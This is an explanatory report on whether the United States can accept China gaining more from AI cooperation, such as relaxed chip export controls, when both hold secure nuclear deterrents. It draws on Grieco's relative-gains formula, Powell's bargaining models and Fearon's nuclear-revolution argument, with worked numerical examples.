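# Relative and absolute gains in US–China AI competition when both nuclear deterrents are secure

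## What are relative and absolute gains, and what is secure nuclear deterrence?

In international relations, an absolute gain is what a state receives from a deal compared with having no deal. A relative gain is what it receives compared with what its rival receives. The two measures can conflict, and since the 1980s scholars have argued over which one governments follow. The debate is relevant to the United States and China because they are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and many possible AI agreements between them would help both countries, but not equally.

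Suppose Washington relaxes its export controls, the limits it places on selling advanced AI chips abroad. American chipmakers earn more, and Chinese firms get computing power they could not otherwise have bought. Suppose also that this deal is worth 3 units to the United States and 6 to China, and that both gain nothing without it. (These figures are invented. No common unit exists for chip revenue, computing power and military advantage, and in a real negotiation the two sides would also disagree about how to measure them.) A government that cares only about absolute gains accepts the deal because 3 is more than 0. A government that also cares about relative gains sees that the deal would leave it 3 units behind China, so it may refuse, giving up its own 3 units to prevent China from gaining 6.

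That need not be spiteful. If China can use the extra computing power to build better weapons or gain a stronger position in the next trade dispute, today's gain of 3 units may hurt the United States later. Conversion means turning an economic or technological advantage into the means to conquer, coerce or out-bargain a rival, and much of the disagreement is about how easily this happens.

Both countries also have nuclear weapons. If neither could conquer the other without losing its own cities, the United States may be able to accept China getting its 6 units. But conquest may never have been the main thing the United States had to fear from a richer and more advanced China.

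### Cheating and falling behind

Both sides of the scholarly dispute start from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that can protect them or enforce their agreements. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) argued that states therefore cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises, because they cannot hand final control over their conduct to a higher authority.

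Institutionalists see this as the main obstacle, but they think states can often overcome it, because repeated dealings, information and rules let self-interested states cooperate under anarchy. The central texts are Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) and his article with Robert Axelrod, *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985). Keohane accepted the realist premises that states are selfish and that nobody enforces agreements between them, and set out to show that "the characteristic pessimism of Realism does not follow". Grieco (1988) quoted that line in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* before attacking it.

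The institutionalists' main tool was the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither cheated. Miller (2025) gives an example in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*. Each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater loses nothing and the other loses 10. In a single round, both cheat. If they cheat in each of three rounds, each loses 15 in total, compared with 3 if they had cooperated throughout.

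When a game is repeated, each player has a reason not to cheat, because the other can retaliate in later rounds. This works only if the players don't know which round is the last. If they do, they will both cheat in that round, and because they expect this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before. Axelrod and Keohane argued that international institutions strengthen the effect of repetition by tying present conduct to future dealings. A standing agreement with reporting rules makes cheating easier to detect and gives the victim a recognised way to respond.

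Realists hold that anarchy makes states guard their power and security against rivals, and that this limits cooperation even when nobody cheats. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states that feel insecure have to ask "Who will gain more?" as well as whether both will gain. If the gains divide two to one, the state with the larger share may use it to damage or destroy the other. In Waltz's account, this worry arises even if neither side is aggressive, because each is uncertain what the other will want and do in future, and no treaty can remove that uncertainty.

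Joseph Grieco's article turned this passage into a direct challenge to Axelrod and Keohane. He argued that they had treated anarchy as the lack of anyone to enforce agreements, while realists also see it as the lack of anyone to protect states. A state without a protector has to consider how every arrangement affects its position relative to others. Grieco called such states "defensive positionalists" and distinguished them from states that want to come first. He accepted that some states may want that, but argued that all states fear others will pull ahead.

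The chip deal shows how the two fears differ. China might promise to keep the chips in civilian data centres and then pass some to a military laboratory. Institutionalists would address this cheating with inspections, chips that report their location, and a threat to stop the next shipment. But if China keeps every promise and still ends up 3 units ahead, better inspection won't close the gap. Washington could only ask for a different split or find some reason to think the gap harmless.

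Realists and institutionalists disagree less about the United States and China than their general statements suggest. As Grieco reported their views, Keohane thought relative gains would impede cooperation only where states compete for "positional goods" such as status, and Charles Lipson, another institutionalist, expected them to matter only in security relationships. Grieco thought they mattered everywhere, even among allies. But few people would deny that the United States and China have a security relationship, so Lipson too might expect trouble over AI. Grieco thought that to prove their theory the stronger one, institutionalists should show that it held for military dealings between East and West. US–China cooperation on AI is close to a present-day version of that test. Success would be impressive evidence for the institutionalists, but failure would be much less informative, since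 both schools can explain it.

### Grieco's formula

Grieco wrote the realist view of what a state wants as an equation:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and U is the value the state puts on the deal after accounting for the gap between them. The coefficient k is the state's sensitivity to gaps, meaning the weight it puts on its partner's larger payoff. When k is zero, the second term vanishes and the state maximises only its absolute gains, as in the institutionalist models.

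For the United States in the chip deal, V is 3 and W is 6, so U = 3 − 3k. The United States accepts the deal if k is below 1, is indifferent if k is 1, and refuses if k is above 1. More generally, a state that would gain less than its partner refuses if k exceeds V/(W − V), its own gain divided by the gap in gains. The same condition gives the most unequal split that a state with a given k will accept.

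| k | Value of the 3-and-6 deal to the United States | Split at which it breaks even (partner's gain to its own) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | none; it accepts any positive gain |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.5 to 1 |

Under this formula, even a state that is very sensitive to relative gains accepts an equal split. It rejects only deals that favor the other side too heavily, so a better offer can sometimes rescue an agreement. With k at 2, the United States would refuse a deal that gave it 3 units and China 6, but would accept if China handed back a little more than 0.6 of a unit. Grieco knew of real payments of this kind, such as the special subsidies that helped draw Italy and Ireland into the European Monetary System, the exchange-rate arrangement of 1979.

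The formula also connects the two fears that the chip deal separated, which can be shown with invented payoffs for cheating. If China complies but the United States cheats, for example by taking payment and shipping crippled chips, the United States gains 5 and China loses 2. Once either side cheats, the deal ends permanently and both payoffs return to zero.

With k at 0, honesty is worth 3 a round to the United States and cheating is worth 5 once, so it will stay honest if it values the next round at 40 per cent or more of the present one. With k at 0.5, honesty is worth only 1.5 and cheating is worth 8.5, because hurting China now counts as a benefit. The United States must then value the next round at 82 per cent or more of the present one to stay honest. With k at 1, the honest deal is worth nothing, and the United States will cheat however much it values future rounds. A state that worries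 about gaps is therefore harder to keep honest well before it would refuse a deal outright. When k is above 1, it prefers no deal to an honest one, which game theorists call deadlock, and there is no agreement to enforce.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, noticed that Grieco's formula does not match Grieco's prose, which says that a state turns down a deal if it expects its partner to gain more. In Lieshout's example, one state expects 25 units and its partner 60, so the prose rule means refusal. But with k at 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is positive, so the state accepts. Lieshout treated this as a defect in the equation. It seems fairer to blame the prose, because states often sign unequal agreements. A theory in which a larger gap counts more heavily against a deal is more likely to be true than one in which any gap rules it out.

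Lieshout's more serious objection is that Grieco never said what value of U counts as a refusal and paid too little attention to what happens if there is no deal. A state facing certain destruction by a common enemy will join an ally who profits far more from the alliance, because the alternative is worse. In the chip calculation above, both countries stay at zero without a deal. Suppose instead that China, cut off from American chips, builds its own industry and moves 4 units ahead anyway. Refusing the deal is then worth −4k to the United States, while accepting it is still worth 3 − 3k, which is better at every value of k. Two officials in Washington could be equally anxious about China and still disagree about selling it chips, only because they forecast differently what China would do without them.

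For the same reason, a refusal does not reveal how large k is. The United States might reject a deal that gives it 3 and China 6 because it fears the gap, or because it hopes to get a deal that gives it 5 and China 4. The second motive reflects distributional conflict, a dispute over which of several mutually beneficial deals to adopt, which can arise even between states that don't care about relative gains. Miller thinks the whole debate is misguided because the two schools disagree about what to assume about states' preferences, not about how states have been observed to behave. This criticism has some merit, but it still helps to ask what would make k larger or smaller, as *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) does when it traces the concern for relative gains to the constraints states face.

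Grieco had his own answer. He never treated k as a fixed number. He likened it to a term in Lewis Richardson's mathematical model of arms races, which stands for how strongly one state fears another and so feels it must match the other's weapons. In Lieshout's quotation, k is always above zero, "even in interaction with allies". According to Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes on Grieco's argument, these are the conditions that move it:

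- k is lower between long-term allies who face a common enemy.
- k is higher for a state in relative decline.
- k is higher when the partner can easily convert its gains into military capability.

Pairs such as the United States and Canada, or Norway and Sweden, are at the bottom of the range because they have real assurance that they will not fight each other. The United States and China have no such assurance and no common enemy. Many Americans believe their country's lead is shrinking, and AI has many military uses. Going by Grieco's list, k should be high for the United States. China's leaders have their own reasons for a high k, but they would gain more from this deal than the United States would, so under the formula, the more they care about the gap, the more willing they are to sign.

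### Secure nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons are not on that list, but they are relevant because much of the fear behind k is about what a stronger rival could do by force.

A state has a second-strike capability if it can answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike of its own. This depends on how many of its weapons survive the attack, which is why nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines, move them around on trucks and bury them in hardened silos. If a surprise attack destroyed 90 per cent of a country's 300 warheads, 30 would be left. Those 30 could wreck 30 cities if they reached their targets, and it would make little difference whether the attacker had started with 300 warheads or 3,000.

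Secure nuclear deterrence is the condition in which each of two rivals has a second-strike capability that the other cannot remove. It is also called mutual nuclear vulnerability, because each side's cities remain open to destruction. Each side relies on the other not wanting to lose its own cities. Secure deterrence raises the cost of fighting, meaning what a state expects to lose by going to war even if it wins. In an all-out war between two such states, even the winner would lose more than it could hope to take.

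The safety that secure nuclear deterrence provides depends on an absolute quantity. A state needs enough surviving warheads to do unbearable damage, and it still has enough if its rival's arsenal or economy doubles. Nuclear deterrence therefore fits awkwardly with realism, which holds that a state's security depends on its power relative to other states.

Waltz wrote that states "that feel insecure" must ask who will gain more. Elsewhere in the same book, he wrote that states can safely pursue other goals, including profit, only when their survival is assured. If a second-strike capability assures survival, a realist could accept that a state with one may worry less about a 3-and-6 deal.

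Miller's criticism of the prisoner's dilemma supports the same conclusion. He observes that once one player can eliminate the other, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because there is no second round. Secure deterrence rules out conquest, so the game continues to repeat, as Axelrod and Keohane's argument requires.

Still, realists made most of these arguments well aware of nuclear weapons. When Grieco published in 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union had been able to destroy each other for decades, and he cited a body of work on the continuing usefulness of force in the nuclear age. In a later article, Waltz granted that nuclear weapons had decisively changed how some states provide for their security, but he held that they had not changed anarchy. A nuclear-armed state is harder to destroy, but it still has no higher authority to appeal to when a rival pressures it.

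The rest of this report assumes that the United States and China both have a second-strike capability and will keep it, whatever happens in AI. This assumption could fail. AI might one day help a navy find submarines or help a defence shoot down missiles, and if it did so well enough, the fear of conquest would fully return. But with the assumption in place, we can ask how much of the worry about relative gains depends on that fear.

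There are two rival answers. The first is that secure deterrence matters quite a lot. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Secure deterrence makes an all-out attack a terrible choice however much they arm. A China with more computing power is then richer and possibly more troublesome, but it cannot use its lead to end the United States as an independent country. So k falls. If it falls to 0.5, Washington values the chip deal at 1.5 units and has good reason to sign, provided it can deal with cheating in the ways the institutionalists describe. Fearon has also considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, where the technological gap might be far wider.

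On the second answer, k stays high for reasons unrelated to conquest. A secure deterrent does not protect a country's chip industry from a better-funded competitor, or stop a rival from cutting off a technology that everyone depends on. It also does nothing for status, the one good that Keohane agreed states would compare. A government with those worries could be certain that nobody will ever invade it and still have a k of 1.5. The same deal is then worth −1.5, and Washington turns it down.

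## When does a rival's larger gain become a danger?

Whether secure deterrence lowers k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, depends on why states care about those gaps. Grieco listed conditions that raise or lower this concern, but he still treated it as part of what a state wants. In 1991, Powell assumed that states care only about their own payoffs, which sets k to zero, and looked for circumstances in which they would still reject a profitable deal because the rival gains more.

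Powell's article keeps states' preferences fixed and varies the constraints they face, above all the cost of fighting. Miller explains this by comparing it to how economists treat firms. They assume that a firm maximises profit whether it has a monopoly or a thousand competitors. The monopolist is no greedier than other firms, but it charges more because its customers have nowhere else to go.

The argument covers two periods. In the first, two states can make a deal that enriches both, though one gains more. In the second, either can use force, and the state that gained more is now more likely to win. A state that looks ahead weighs what it gains in the first period against what it might lose in the second. It cares about its rival's larger gain only because a relative loss today may become an absolute loss later. That happens only if fighting would do the stronger state little enough harm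 that it would choose to fight.

### The same deal under a cheap war and a ruinous one

In a simple model, states A and B each hold 100 units of territory and wealth. They are equally matched, so each would win a war with a probability of 0.5. The winner takes all 200 units, and fighting costs each side 4. War is then worth 0.5 × 200 − 4 = 96 to either state, less than the 100 it already has, so neither attacks. As Powell (1996) explains, when the existing division of benefits roughly matches the distribution of power, a war would on average produce much the same division, and the gains from force are too small to cover its costs.

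Suppose the two states consider a deal worth 3 to A and 6 to B, as in the chip example. Each spends its gain as it arrives, so a war would still be fought over only the original 200. But B's gain also strengthens its army, which raises its chance of winning to 0.55. War is now worth 0.55 × 200 − 4 = 106 to B, which holds only 100. B can therefore credibly threaten to attack unless A hands over at least 6.

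A would concede the 6 rather than fight. With a 0.45 chance of winning, war is worth only 86 to A, so B could demand up to 14 before A preferred to fight. The deal therefore leaves A with at most 100 + 3 − 6 = 97. A would keep 100 without the deal, so it refuses.

Suppose instead that each side would lose 100 units by fighting, as it might if both had secure nuclear deterrents. War is then worth 0.55 × 200 − 100 = 10 to B, so attacking would leave B 90 units worse off. B's threat to attack is therefore not credible. A accepts the deal and keeps its 103, even though its preferences are the same as before.

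| Cost of fighting to each side | Value of war to B after the deal | Least A must concede | Most A can end with | A's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 106 | 6 | 97 | refuses |
| 7 | 103 | 3 | 100 | indifferent |
| 9 | 101 | 1 | 102 | accepts if B asks for little more than 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 103 | accepts |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 103 | accepts |

B's threat disappears once fighting would cost it 10, far less than the 100 a nuclear war would cost. A very destructive conventional war might be enough, and so might a small risk of a nuclear one. If B saw a one-in-ten chance that a war would turn nuclear and cost it 100 rather than 4, its expected cost would be 13.6. The fear of conquest should therefore fade well before anyone is certain that a war would go nuclear.

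More generally, A refuses a deal when it would raise the value of B's war option by more than the losses from fighting plus A's own gain. In the example, a shift of 5 percentage points on stakes of 200 is worth 10 to B, which is more than 4 + 3.

B's gain of 6 does not appear in that rule because it matters only through its effect on the odds. The economic gap can therefore be a poor guide to the danger, which depends on how far B can convert its gain into military advantage. A should sign even if B would earn 60 from selling films to A's citizens, provided B could not put the money to military use. But A should refuse a deal that earned B only 1, a third of A's own gain, if it gave B a component that raised its chance of winning by 5 percentage points.

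At a fighting cost of 4, A values the 3-and-6 deal at −3 at best, which is what Grieco's formula gives when k is 2. At a cost of 7 the matching k is 1, and at 10 or more it is zero. So k becomes something to predict from the circumstances. Powell (1994), in *Anarchy in international relations theory*, allowed that Grieco's formula might serve as a "reduced form", a shorthand that gives the results of a fuller model without the mechanism. He objected that the formula fits only some models, while Grieco apparently took it to be true of all of them. The films and the component support Powell's objection, because a government could have a k of zero for one and a very high k for the other at the same time, with the same rival.

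The example is simplified. It assumes that both sides receive their gains, the 3 and the 6, while Powell's 1991 model also covers whether cooperation is feasible. It has one confrontation and one jump in the odds, whereas in the model of a rising state in Powell's *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004), the odds move in steps over many periods. Both sides in the example know how much a war would harm the other. If A had to guess, it might offer B too little and end up in a war that neither wanted. A also cannot respond by arming, as the states in Fearon's 2018 model can.

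Assuming that the winner could not seize the 9 units of gains does not change the result. If it could, war at a cost of 4 would be worth 110.95 to B, which would otherwise hold 106. A would have to concede at least 4.95 and would end with at most 98.05, so it would still refuse. Treating war as a deliberate choice is a more serious simplification, because a state that would never choose a nuclear war might still threaten to run some risk of one.

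### Why the two sides may be unable to split the gains differently

A's refusal forfeits 9 units that the two states could have shared, so B has a reason to offer better terms. If B's chance of winning rises to 0.55 however they split the profit, A needs more than 6 of the 9 units. A split of 7 to A and 2 to B would work, provided B later settles for a concession of 6, leaving A with 101 and B with 108. If the odds instead depend on how they split the profit, they can take 4.5 each without either side getting stronger or having reason to fear the deal.

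Fearon (1998) argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that a fear of relative gains blocks a mutually beneficial deal only if the states cannot promise not to exploit their future power and also cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves the present balance. He complained that realists had never explained when such a division would be impossible. Grieco's answer was that states sometimes do receive unequal gains, and that it was "implausible" to expect them to bargain such worries away "as a matter of course". Fearon quoted this answer and considered it a bare assertion.

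A small change to the example gives Grieco a better answer than the one he offered. If the deal raises B's chance of winning to 0.6, war is worth 116 to B, so A will keep at most 84 of the original 200. Even if A took all 9 units of profit, it would end with 93, less than the 100 it started with. B cannot make up the difference from its own 100, because once it is stronger it can take that payment back. With fighting costs of 4, any increase of more than 6.5 percentage points in B's chance of winning makes every split unacceptable to A.

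If the danger of selling advanced chips to China lies in their military use, a higher price would not remove it. Washington could charge more, which would shift profit from China to the United States, but China would still have the computing power.

The usual institutionalist remedy, the threat of retaliation in a repeated game, does not help much either. Fearon placed the relative-gains problem in the same family as the prisoner's dilemma, since both arise because states cannot bind themselves to keep agreements. But if a deal shifts the balance of power, the threat that would otherwise deter cheating may be too weak by the time it is needed. For example, threatening to stop the next shipment has little effect on a buyer that already has what it wanted.

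A smaller deal is often more promising. Suppose A and B can carry out the original 3-and-6 deal in instalments, with B's chance of winning a war rising in proportion. After two-fifths of the deal, that chance is 0.52 and war is worth exactly 100 to B, so B still cannot credibly threaten it. A has gained 1.2 and lost nothing. After that, A gains another 0.6 but loses at least 2 for each percentage point added to B's chance of winning, so A stops. The losses from fighting give A a margin within which it can let B get ahead, and even a frightened government should prefer a cap on such trade to a ban if it can tell roughly where the margin ends.

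It is difficult to tell when a rival's larger gain becomes a danger. Fearon noted that states that strongly dislike risk and are unsure how the gains will be divided might in principle prefer no deal to every possible split. AI seems a likely case, because nobody can say with any confidence whether a given shipment of chips would move the military odds by 5 percentage points or by 0.05. A cautious government may plan for the larger number.

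A state may refuse a deal because it fears the other side's larger gain or because it is holding out for better terms. Fearon therefore set a demanding standard for relative-gains explanations. They require evidence that leaders feared a particular disadvantage would later expose them to military danger or to economic extortion by the other state. Worry about whether the country's high-technology firms will prosper is not enough, because a state that cared only about absolute gains would worry about that too.

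Nuclear-armed rivals may hold out because they fear conquest or because they want better terms, and secure deterrence could affect these motives differently. In Fearon's model, the more states value the future, the harder they bargain over terms they will have to live with for a long time. If secure deterrence makes both governments expect to deal with each other for decades, it could prolong bargaining even as it reduces the fear of conquest. The delay need not be long. In one of his numerical cases, the better terms are worth 20 per cent more than the worse ones and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. Even in the slowest equilibrium, they agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time.

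### Two rivals or many?

Duncan Snidal, writing in the same journal and year as Powell, took the opposite approach. He assumed that states care about relative gains and worked out how much this would harm cooperation.

Concern for relative gains harms cooperation most when there are only two states and they care about nothing else. A deal that gives A 3 and B 6 is then worth −3 to A and +3 to B, and swapping the shares reverses the signs. An equal split is worth zero to both, the same as no deal. Whatever one side wins the other loses, so they have nothing to agree on. Snidal accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two such states.

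The conflict eases as soon as the states also care about absolute gains, just as a lower k made the chip deal acceptable under Grieco's formula. Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less when the underlying situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. For example, two countries may have no reason to cheat once they have chosen a common technical standard.

Concern about relative gains weakens further when there are more states. Suppose a deal gives A 3, B 6 and outsiders nothing, and A cares only about its own gain minus the average gain of all the other states. If B is the only other state, A scores 3 − 6 = −3. With one outsider, the average gain of the other two is 3, so A scores 0. With two outsiders, the average is 2 and A scores +1. A would then sign the deal even though it falls behind B, because it moves ahead of both outsiders and its overall score is positive.

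Staying out of a deal is also dangerous when others can go ahead without you. Fearon made the related point that when several parties are bargaining, a state that holds out for better terms risks being excluded. In the talks over the Single European Act, the treaty that set up Europe's single market, France and Germany let Britain know they could form a free trade area without it.

Countries other than the United States and China also have a stake in AI. Taiwanese, South Korean, Japanese and Dutch firms supply much of what goes into advanced chips or the machines that make them, and many governments want the finished systems. But how reassuring Snidal's result is depends on how much a state worries about each of the others. If A gives B 80 per cent of the weight when comparing gains, and divides the rest among outsiders that gain nothing, the deal that gives A 3 and B 6 scores 3 − 0.8 × 6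 = −1.8 for A, however many outsiders there are. The score is negative whenever B's weight is above 50 per cent.

For the military uses of the most advanced AI, well over half of Washington's concern is probably about China, which would make the rivalry close to a two-player game. The main suppliers are also mostly American allies or partners. An American official may count their gains as gains for the American side, which reduces the many players to two sides.

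A rival's larger gain is less dangerous in ordinary commerce. If Washington refuses to sell a product that others can supply, China gets it anyway and American firms lose the sale, so the refusal does not reduce China's relative gain. Snidal thought that relative gains might affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states dominate. Here, the United States would plausibly share more with its allies than with China but continue some trade with China.

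In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco charged that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal answered with a further proof that his central result, that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, did not depend on the assumptions Grieco disliked. Grieco called Powell's model constructive but thought it ignored other important reasons why states are sensitive to gaps in gains. Powell defended the value of trying different assumptions about preferences and constraints. He and Snidal each presented their work as drawing on both realism and institutionalism.

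For two states with secure deterrents, Grieco's criticism of Powell matters more than his criticism of Snidal. In the worked example, A stops worrying at a fighting cost of 10 because B can hurt it only by going to war. If B could also use its lead to put pressure on A's economy, the prospect of a ruinous war would not protect A from that pressure, and A would still have some reason to worry.

### When power shifts quickly

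So far, A has been able to preserve the balance of power by refusing the deal. But AI might shift that balance whatever the two governments sign, if one country's laboratories get ahead. Powell concludes in a 2004 article that when refusing a deal cannot prevent a shift in power, bargaining breaks down if the shift is large and fast enough, even if neither side is hiding anything.

In the version closest to the US–China case, a declining state and a rising state share a territory that yields benefits in every period. The declining state either attacks or proposes a new division, and the rising state can accept, reject or fight. A war settles the matter for good. The rising state's chance of winning goes up by a known amount each period for some time, and both sides know everything else about the game too. The declining state is sure to prefer war if

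δΔ > (1 − δ)p + d + δr

Here Δ is the rise in the rising state's chance of winning from one period to the next, and p is its present chance. The costs of fighting to the declining and the rising state are d and r, as shares of what the territory yields. δ is the weight both states give to the next period compared with this one. When δ is close to 1, the condition is roughly that Δ exceeds d + r, so bargaining fails if the shift in a single period is larger than the two sides' combined costs of fighting.

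The rising state would prefer to avoid this war. It would like to promise its rival generous terms for years to come, but both sides know it will want to break that promise once it is stronger. The most it can do now is concede all of the current period's benefits, which may not compensate its rival for a loss that lasts indefinitely.

A and B can be put in the same position by treating the 200 units as the territory's yield each period and their costs of 4 each as losses that recur every period. Suppose B's chance of winning will rise to 0.55 next period, whether or not the two sides reach a deal. Attacking now is worth 96 a period to A. If A waits, it can count on at most 94 a period from then on. The shift is worth 10 and the two sides' costs total 8, so A attacks if it values the next period at more than about 98 per cent of this one. If fighting costs each side 100, the combined cost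 equals everything at stake, and no shift is large enough to make A attack, even if B goes from certain defeat to certain victory.

Powell had suggested in earlier work that differences in economic growth shift military power too slowly to explain wars in this way, though he admitted that realistic numbers are extremely hard to choose for such a simple model. A rough calculation supports him. If one of two equal economies grows 3 per cent more than the other in a year, its share of their combined output rises from 50 to 50.7 per cent. If its chance of winning a war follows that share, the chance rises by 0.7 points, against combined costs of 4 points in the example. For a 4-point rise in a year, it would have to outgrow the other by about 17 per cent. To create this danger, AI would have to produce a far wider difference in growth than great powers normally see, or else improve weapons and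 planning directly.

If AI did shift power that fast, secure deterrence would still remove the motive for a deliberate preventive war. But the mechanism behind such wars would remain, and it can lead to costly fights that don't involve armies. Powell found it in coups, civil wars and domestic politics as well as in wars between states. His general condition is that the expected shift in what one side can guarantee itself is larger than what the two sides together save by avoiding a costly fight.

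One of his cases concerns a political party that seldom wins office. When it does win, it protects its policies with rules that burden even itself, because its opponents will probably return soon and would otherwise undo them. A country that expects to lose its lead in AI has a similar reason to cut off a rival's supplies while doing so still hurts the rival, even if it also harms its own companies. Such measures do the country far less harm than a nuclear war would, so a much smaller shift is enough to make them attractive. A fast-moving technology could therefore wreck agreements between two countries that don't intend to attack each other.

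The danger depends on how much power shifts between one round of bargaining and the next. If the two governments can revise their terms every few months, a steady shift may never be large enough between revisions to break the deal. A ten-year agreement in a fast-changing field, however, would be fragile from the start. A sudden breakthrough would be harder to handle because the governments could not spread its effects over several rounds. The country about to make it would have to compensate its rival beforehand with something it could not later take back.

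The states in Powell's model know which of them is rising, but American and Chinese officials may not. Each government could believe that it is about to fall behind. Both would then want to use their advantages while they last, even though at most one of them can be right.

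## Would secure nuclear arsenals make a rival's AI gains safe to accept?

In the worked example, A could let B gain more once B would lose more from a war than it could win. Scholars of nuclear strategy had reached a similar conclusion about a quarter of a century before Powell, without a mathematical model. Their argument, known as the nuclear revolution, is that a state with nuclear weapons can devastate an enemy without first defeating its army, so the relative size of two countries' economies and armies no longer decides which can conquer the other. On this view, a rival's faster growth threatens a state's survival less than it once did.

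If the argument holds for AI, the United States could accept a chip deal that gave China 6 units and itself 3 without fearing for its survival. But the argument was originally about tanks and missiles, not how to divide the profits from a technology.

### Hurting an enemy without beating its army

The first step in the argument comes from Thomas Schelling, an economist who became one of the main theorists of nuclear strategy. In *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966), he pointed out that Japan was defenceless by August 1945, and that the United States could probably have exterminated its population without nuclear weapons, using ordinary bombs, blockade and disease. Nuclear weapons made killing on that scale much quicker and changed the order of events in war.

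In earlier wars, an army usually had to defeat the opposing army before it could do its worst to enemy civilians. In the First World War, neither side could do anything decisive to the other's civilians until it had beaten the troops protecting them. Nuclear missiles can fly over an army, so a country that is losing on the battlefield can still destroy the winner's cities.

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, gave the usual account, in which neither superpower could protect itself in an all-out war, so neither could win one. He noted that in crises each side made concessions to avoid coming too close to war. The more he learned about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the more it looked to him like a compromise rather than an American victory. The United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union that year, but President Kennedy still offered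 a concession in return.

Schelling's argument requires both sides to have a second-strike capability, meaning that each could still retaliate after a surprise attack. Without it, they are like two gunfighters in a Western town who can each kill the other, but only the slower one dies in a gunfight. If a surprise attack can destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons, the efficiency of nuclear weapons makes them ideal for starting a war.

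### Why economic size matters less

James Fearon applied the argument to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), a collection from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He began with North Korea, whose population is less than half of South Korea's, 7 per cent of the United States' and 2 per cent of China's, and whose economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Before nuclear weapons, a country like that would have been almost helpless against a determined major power unless another major power protected it. Today North Korea can deter an invasion by itself. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have not helped it remove the Kim family or stop North Korea's weapons programme.

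Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety depended on the size of its forces relative to its enemy's. Force size ultimately depended on population and economic output, so a rival's growth was alarming. Fearon thinks that for any country with a minimally adequate nuclear force, safety no longer depends on how its population and output compare with a rival's.

Between the United States and China, growth probably no longer leads to conquest, but nuclear weapons may be only part of the reason. Nobody could easily occupy either country even if nuclear weapons did not exist. North Korea's survival is not clear evidence that nuclear weapons prevent conquest, because the country had lasted half a century before it first tested a bomb in 2006, with China as an ally and Seoul within range of its guns.

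Fearon used the term AGI to cover everything from current machine learning to systems far more capable than people, and he applied the same reasoning to all of it. He argued that even if AI gave one country massive economic growth, that country would gain no meaningful advantage over a nuclear-armed adversary in the "classical military sense", meaning the ability to turn wealth into operations that take territory. Realists had feared this use of wealth most.

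Fearon also doubted that military gains would arrive as fast as the software. An AI system might design an excellent drone swarm, but people would still have to build the factories, make thousands of small production decisions, and train an army to use the drones. The greatest military benefit might go to the country that uses AI to make its arms industry far more efficient than anyone else's. In his view, even that country would not gain much ability to coerce North Korea, let alone take it over.

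### Wrestling matches and auctions

Fearon notes that nuclear-armed states can still fight. War between major powers used to be a contest of size, strength and skill, but a serious crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war, or limited nuclear damage, and the side willing to bid higher wins.

In a hypothetical case, suppose a nuclear war would mean a loss of 1,000 units for each side, and A and B are in dispute over an island worth 50 to A and 20 to B. To keep the island, A would accept a risk of nuclear war of up to about 5 per cent, while B would accept only about 2 per cent. B, with its better AI, may well overrun the island in the first days of fighting. But A can then raise the risk to 3 per cent by putting missiles on alert or sending ships where they might collide with B's, and at that level B does better to withdraw. B's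 bigger economy does not increase the risk it will accept, and might even reduce it, since a richer country has more to lose. If the island were worth 20 to A and 50 to B, A would give way instead.

In a real crisis, neither side can see how much the other cares about the outcome, and both have reason to exaggerate. Fearon's claim was also more modest than the example. He wrote that the balance of interests becomes at least as important as the conventional military balance, so the conventional balance still matters somewhat.

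Nuclear deterrence protects a country's most vital interests well but its lesser ones poorly. Fearon accepted that the first country to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize marginal territory, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He thought better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific in the opening stages of an attack on Taiwan. He guessed that AI would help defenders more than attackers overall, because attackers have to cross ground and expose themselves. But nobody can be confident which side would accept more nuclear risk in a war over Taiwan, which matters enormously to Beijing, while Washington would be risking its own cities for a distant island. So a Chinese gain in AI could make such a war more dangerous for the United States even if the American homeland stayed as safe as before.

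### What the argument needs before it applies to a deal

Fearon's chapter is about whether to race for AGI or attack a rival's AI programme, and he concluded that there is less reason for costly or extreme measures than many people suppose. He did not discuss how two countries should share the gains from an agreement. To get from his argument to a conclusion about relative gains, one has to supply several premises:

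1. No rival, however rich, can conquer a state that has a secure deterrent.
2. The deal would not help the rival to remove that deterrent.
3. The government believes both of these things, and acts on what is likely rather than on the worst it can imagine.
4. Conquest was the main thing the government feared from the rival's larger gain.
5. So the government should give that larger gain less weight, which means a lower k.

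Fearon argued for only the first of these. Some deals could affect the deterrent. Chips used to sort sonar recordings might, for example, while chips used to read hospital scans would not. It is also doubtful that conquest was the main fear, since both countries would be hard to conquer even without nuclear weapons. A government with other fears could accept Fearon's whole argument and still have a high k.

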